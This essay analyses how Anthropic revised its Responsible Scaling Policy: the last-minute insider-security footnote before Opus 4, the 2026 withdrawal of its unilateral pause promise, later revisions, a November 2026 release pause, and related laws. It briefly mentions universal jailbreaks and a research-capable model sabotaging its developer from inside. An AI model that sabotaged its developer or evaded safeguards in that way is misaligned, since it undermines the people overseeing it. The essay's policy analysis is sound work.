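Greenblatt objected the day after the release that Anthropic had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute. "Quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic logged the change, gave its reasons, stated on its web page which insiders it was now excluding, and posted a copy with the edits marked. Greenblatt himself appreciated the page. But Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", and whether it was minor depends on how many employees the exclusion covers. Anthropic gave no figure and did not explain which systems employees must have access to for the exclusion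 to apply. Greenblatt guessed that these might include any system that lets staff work with the model weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, in which case the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff.

In its defence, Anthropic argued that insiders matter little to the two dangers that call for ASL-3 security. The first is that the model helps people with basic scientific training make weapons. Anthropic said this risk becomes serious when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much. The second danger comes from a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic worried mainly that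 such a model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

Greenblatt disagreed with both arguments. He argued that as models become more valuable, thieves will have other reasons to steal them, and a stolen model could then spread widely. A less careful developer or a hostile government could also use a stolen model capable of AI research to speed up its own work. He had some sympathy for the argument about weapons and much less for the one about research. The exclusion is therefore easier to defend for Opus 4, where the concern was weapons, than for the more capable models that the same standard would later have to protect.

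He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these insiders from the standard and still meet the rest of it. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against organised cybercrime groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. If an employee could copy the weights unnoticed, a criminal with that employee's login might be able to do the same.

The timing also led Greenblatt to suspect that Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy before 14 May, since it would have had little reason to change the footnote if its security had already met the old standard. Anthropic presented the new protections as a precaution, saying it had not yet determined that Opus 4 needed them. But it could still have been in breach, because the policy requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot show that the model is far enough below that threshold.

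Two innocent explanations are possible. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, so Anthropic may have met the old standard in a way that was too burdensome to keep up. It may also have changed the footnote before deciding that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, though Greenblatt hoped not, since Anthropic would then have made that decision about a week before release.

Anthropic's defences also went further than the footnote required. It reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, which is aimed at the kind of insider the footnote excludes. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, stealing them would take a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and planned to improve its protection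 against "more sophisticated insider threats".

Greenblatt did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal in itself. He was more bothered that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that it had complied, and he expected this to matter much more as models became more dangerous.

### Changing a rule just before it applies

Greenblatt proposed a norm that labs should not substantially weaken a safety policy right as it is about to apply. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes do so, but thought people should regard it as somewhat bad by default, especially if the company gives no satisfactory explanation. In his view, much of the point of publishing a policy is to let outsiders criticise it in advance and push for a better one, which they can't do if the lab changes it days before it applies.

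The argument for allowing such revisions is that labs wrote these rules before the models existed. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it compared its system to "building the airplane while flying it". A lab learns most about a danger as it gets close to it, so even an honest lab will sometimes discover at the last minute that a rule is stricter than it needs to be. If critics punish every late correction, labs may follow rules they believe are mistaken, or write vaguer ones to begin with. On this view, a voluntary policy is useful mainly because it shows a company's current thinking about the risks, and the company should update it when that thinking changes.

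A correction made for good reasons looks the same from outside as one made under commercial pressure, so the company has to explain which it was. Anthropic's explanation for the insider footnote was incomplete. Anthropic argued that insiders mattered little to the two dangers, but did not explain why it had reached that conclusion eight days before a major release. The argument did not depend on new evidence about Opus 4, so Anthropic could have made it in March, when it published version 2.1.

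A short period for public comment would partly address both concerns, since labs could still correct their rules and outsiders could object before the changes took effect. Anthropic could have published the new footnote as a proposal and either met the old standard with temporary measures or delayed releasing Opus 4 for a few weeks. Either course might have been expensive, but outsiders would have had time to ask how many employees the exclusion covered.

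## Whether a pledge that can be revised is worth anything

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its policy, which was not to train or release catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the introduction to version 3.0, which leaves the promise out, Anthropic explained that it had promised to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did, and that it would no longer promise this alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the think tank GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version. The rewrite is therefore a clean test of step 4 in the critics' argument, because it shows what a pledge is worth when a company withdraws it openly.

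### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Security strong enough to stop a state's hackers from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. But Anthropic has stopped promising the stronger protections that more capable models would need.

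Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal, due by January 2027, was to become as good at finding ways around its own weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside attempts. This is real progress, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

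Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers some unreleased models and explains why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If a large part of the explanation is that other companies create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research) and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. METR has nevertheless examined Anthropic's risk reporting. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

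The remaining promise to pause depends on competitors. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and if its own protections are weaker than theirs. Suppose the lab that makes Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, has three close rivals. If all three can make a strong case for safety, the lab has to match them before going on, but if only two can, it has no duty to wait.

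When several companies are close together, one careless rival is enough to remove the duty. Anthropic also used to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when it was unsure, but now it may carry on if it is unsure how careful its rivals are. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic similarly used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind.

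### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. The changes went in both directions.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic says it may pause even when it has no duty to | No new duty |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
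| 3.4 (July 2026) | At least 200 employees see the full risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A risk report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose each cut it makes to the public report | Stricter |

The weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to classify a revision as a weakening or a strengthening. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a team to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The May revision made the threshold easier to reach by requiring a weapon only about as destructive as COVID-19, but harder to reach by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

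Anthropic also narrowed the scope of its risk reports without spelling this out in its change log. In February, the reports had to cover any unreleased model that posed significant extra risks of the kinds listed in the policy, including weapons. By July, Anthropic had limited this requirement to risks from misalignment and automated research, so the reports might omit an unreleased model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. Anthropic could reasonably reply that few people can misuse a model that only its staff can reach, but it did not make that argument in the log.

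### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone can make the world less safe. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued in June that a pause would require several well-resourced labs to take part, and rules on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it.

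Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to implement. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to wait for that level of security might wait for years.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It took precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case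 for asking other companies and governments to act.

Another defence is that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it means an expensive pause. Williams and Freund largely accepted this. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it but used the competitor clause to avoid following it, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the last option.

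The argument about rivals is stronger against a long pause than a short one. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. A company with a two-month lead could stop for six weeks and still be in front, but not if it had to wait for security that nobody knows how to build. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to drop an open-ended promise, but a weaker reason not to replace it with a promise of shorter, fixed delays.

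The argument also assumes that a pause would not change what anyone else does. Williams and Freund thought it might, because a company that stopped at great cost would show that it took the danger seriously, which could push others to act. Anthropic reported that its thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks, but it had never paused under the policy.

### The people who relied on the promise

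Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said this was a different kind of change. He recalled that in years of conversations about the policy, Anthropic employees had said at most that the company would revise it as it learned what made a policy effective. None had told him that the commitment held only if other companies adopted similar ones. He argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had intended it.

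Mowshowitz also complained that people had relied on the promise and that staff had described it as binding. A defender can point out that the competitor clause had made the commitments conditional since October 2024, but Anthropic had not logged that change, so even careful readers could have missed it. Williams and Freund, who were sympathetic to the rewrite, thought Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

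Anthropic probably gained something from that impression. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many people joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asked recruits to say so to the companies they had turned down. Rivals then became more interested in the practice. If the promise to pause attracted some of these people, they worked for Anthropic partly in exchange for a promise it later withdrew. An announcement in 2026, however frank, came too late to inform their decision to join.

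In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework in a list of nine complaints about the company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better, but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei asked people to judge Anthropic by what it had given up for safety, and cited its support for California's AI law and its strong filters against biological weapons. That is a fair way to judge a company's character, but outsiders can't use it to know what the company will do next, which is the purpose of a commitment.

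### Other companies, and other pledges

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, so it is not a neutral judge, and the companies' own texts are a better guide than its grades.

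They confirm the finding for Anthropic. OpenAI's case is less simple because its framework still calls for a halt to development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that if a model came close to a dangerous ability before safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold or adopt additional protocols. The option of adopting additional protocols made this a soft promise from the start. By September 2025 the company had removed the sentence about putting work on hold, though it still required an internal body to approve the safety case before a general release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not exist yet, so Anthropic's example can't explain the removal.

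In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. That promise was plainer than Google DeepMind's, so if Meta has since weakened it, as the institute found, Meta has given up more than Google DeepMind did.

Companies can also neglect a pledge without revising it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises the companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023. They used a detailed rubric for each promise and gave credit for what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

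Low scores don't prove that the companies broke their word. A company that secures its weights well but tells nobody gets no points, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements private. But outsiders could not tell whether most companies were keeping their promise about security, even though nobody had rewritten any of these promises, so a ban on revisions would not have solved the problem. The wide spread in the scores is also evidence against treating all voluntary pledges as equally worthless.

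### A pause without a promise

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models nine months after dropping its promise to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company did this so that safety and security could keep up. Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) added that the pause would last until Anthropic had better internal flagging systems.

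Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei denied that any incident or specific concern caused the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. As a further experiment, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

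These steps count against the idea that a company restrains itself only when it has promised to, and they weaken the claim that a lone pause is futile. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that within hours OpenAI wrote that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. OpenAI had paused twice earlier in the year for its own reasons, so it may not have been following Anthropic. Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay either, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

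But nobody outside the company could have predicted the pause from its policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. In November it reversed that position, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the pause. It was also under pressure. Earlier that month, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

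Anthropic had also just announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quoted Anthropic's stock market filing of 10 November, which based the decision on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not itself met the threshold. Since the policy defines "highly capable" model by model, it is unclear whether the announcement triggered any duty to delay or to get an outside review.

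Both sides can use this announcement. In July Anthropic had narrowed the threshold, which seemed to make it harder to reach, yet four months later it declared the threshold met. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more candid when candour has few consequences. But Anthropic had itself removed most of those consequences. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the nearest equivalent threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security. In November Anthropic chose to spend six weeks on security and other things, without saying what level of security it had to reach.

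### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 therefore makes a company's promise to follow its current framework legally binding, but the company can still weaken the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish material changes.

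The European Union goes further. Companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must record how and why they changed their framework and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own test for this, but the AI Act separately requires it to reduce serious risks, so regulators could object if a revision left the test too weak. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

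These rules may not apply to the documents the critics care about. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a similar document. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If regulators accept the separate document as the legal framework, Anthropic can loosen the RSP without having to justify the change under SB 53.

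Amodei now wants the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This rule would closely resemble the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every company and no company could revise it alone.
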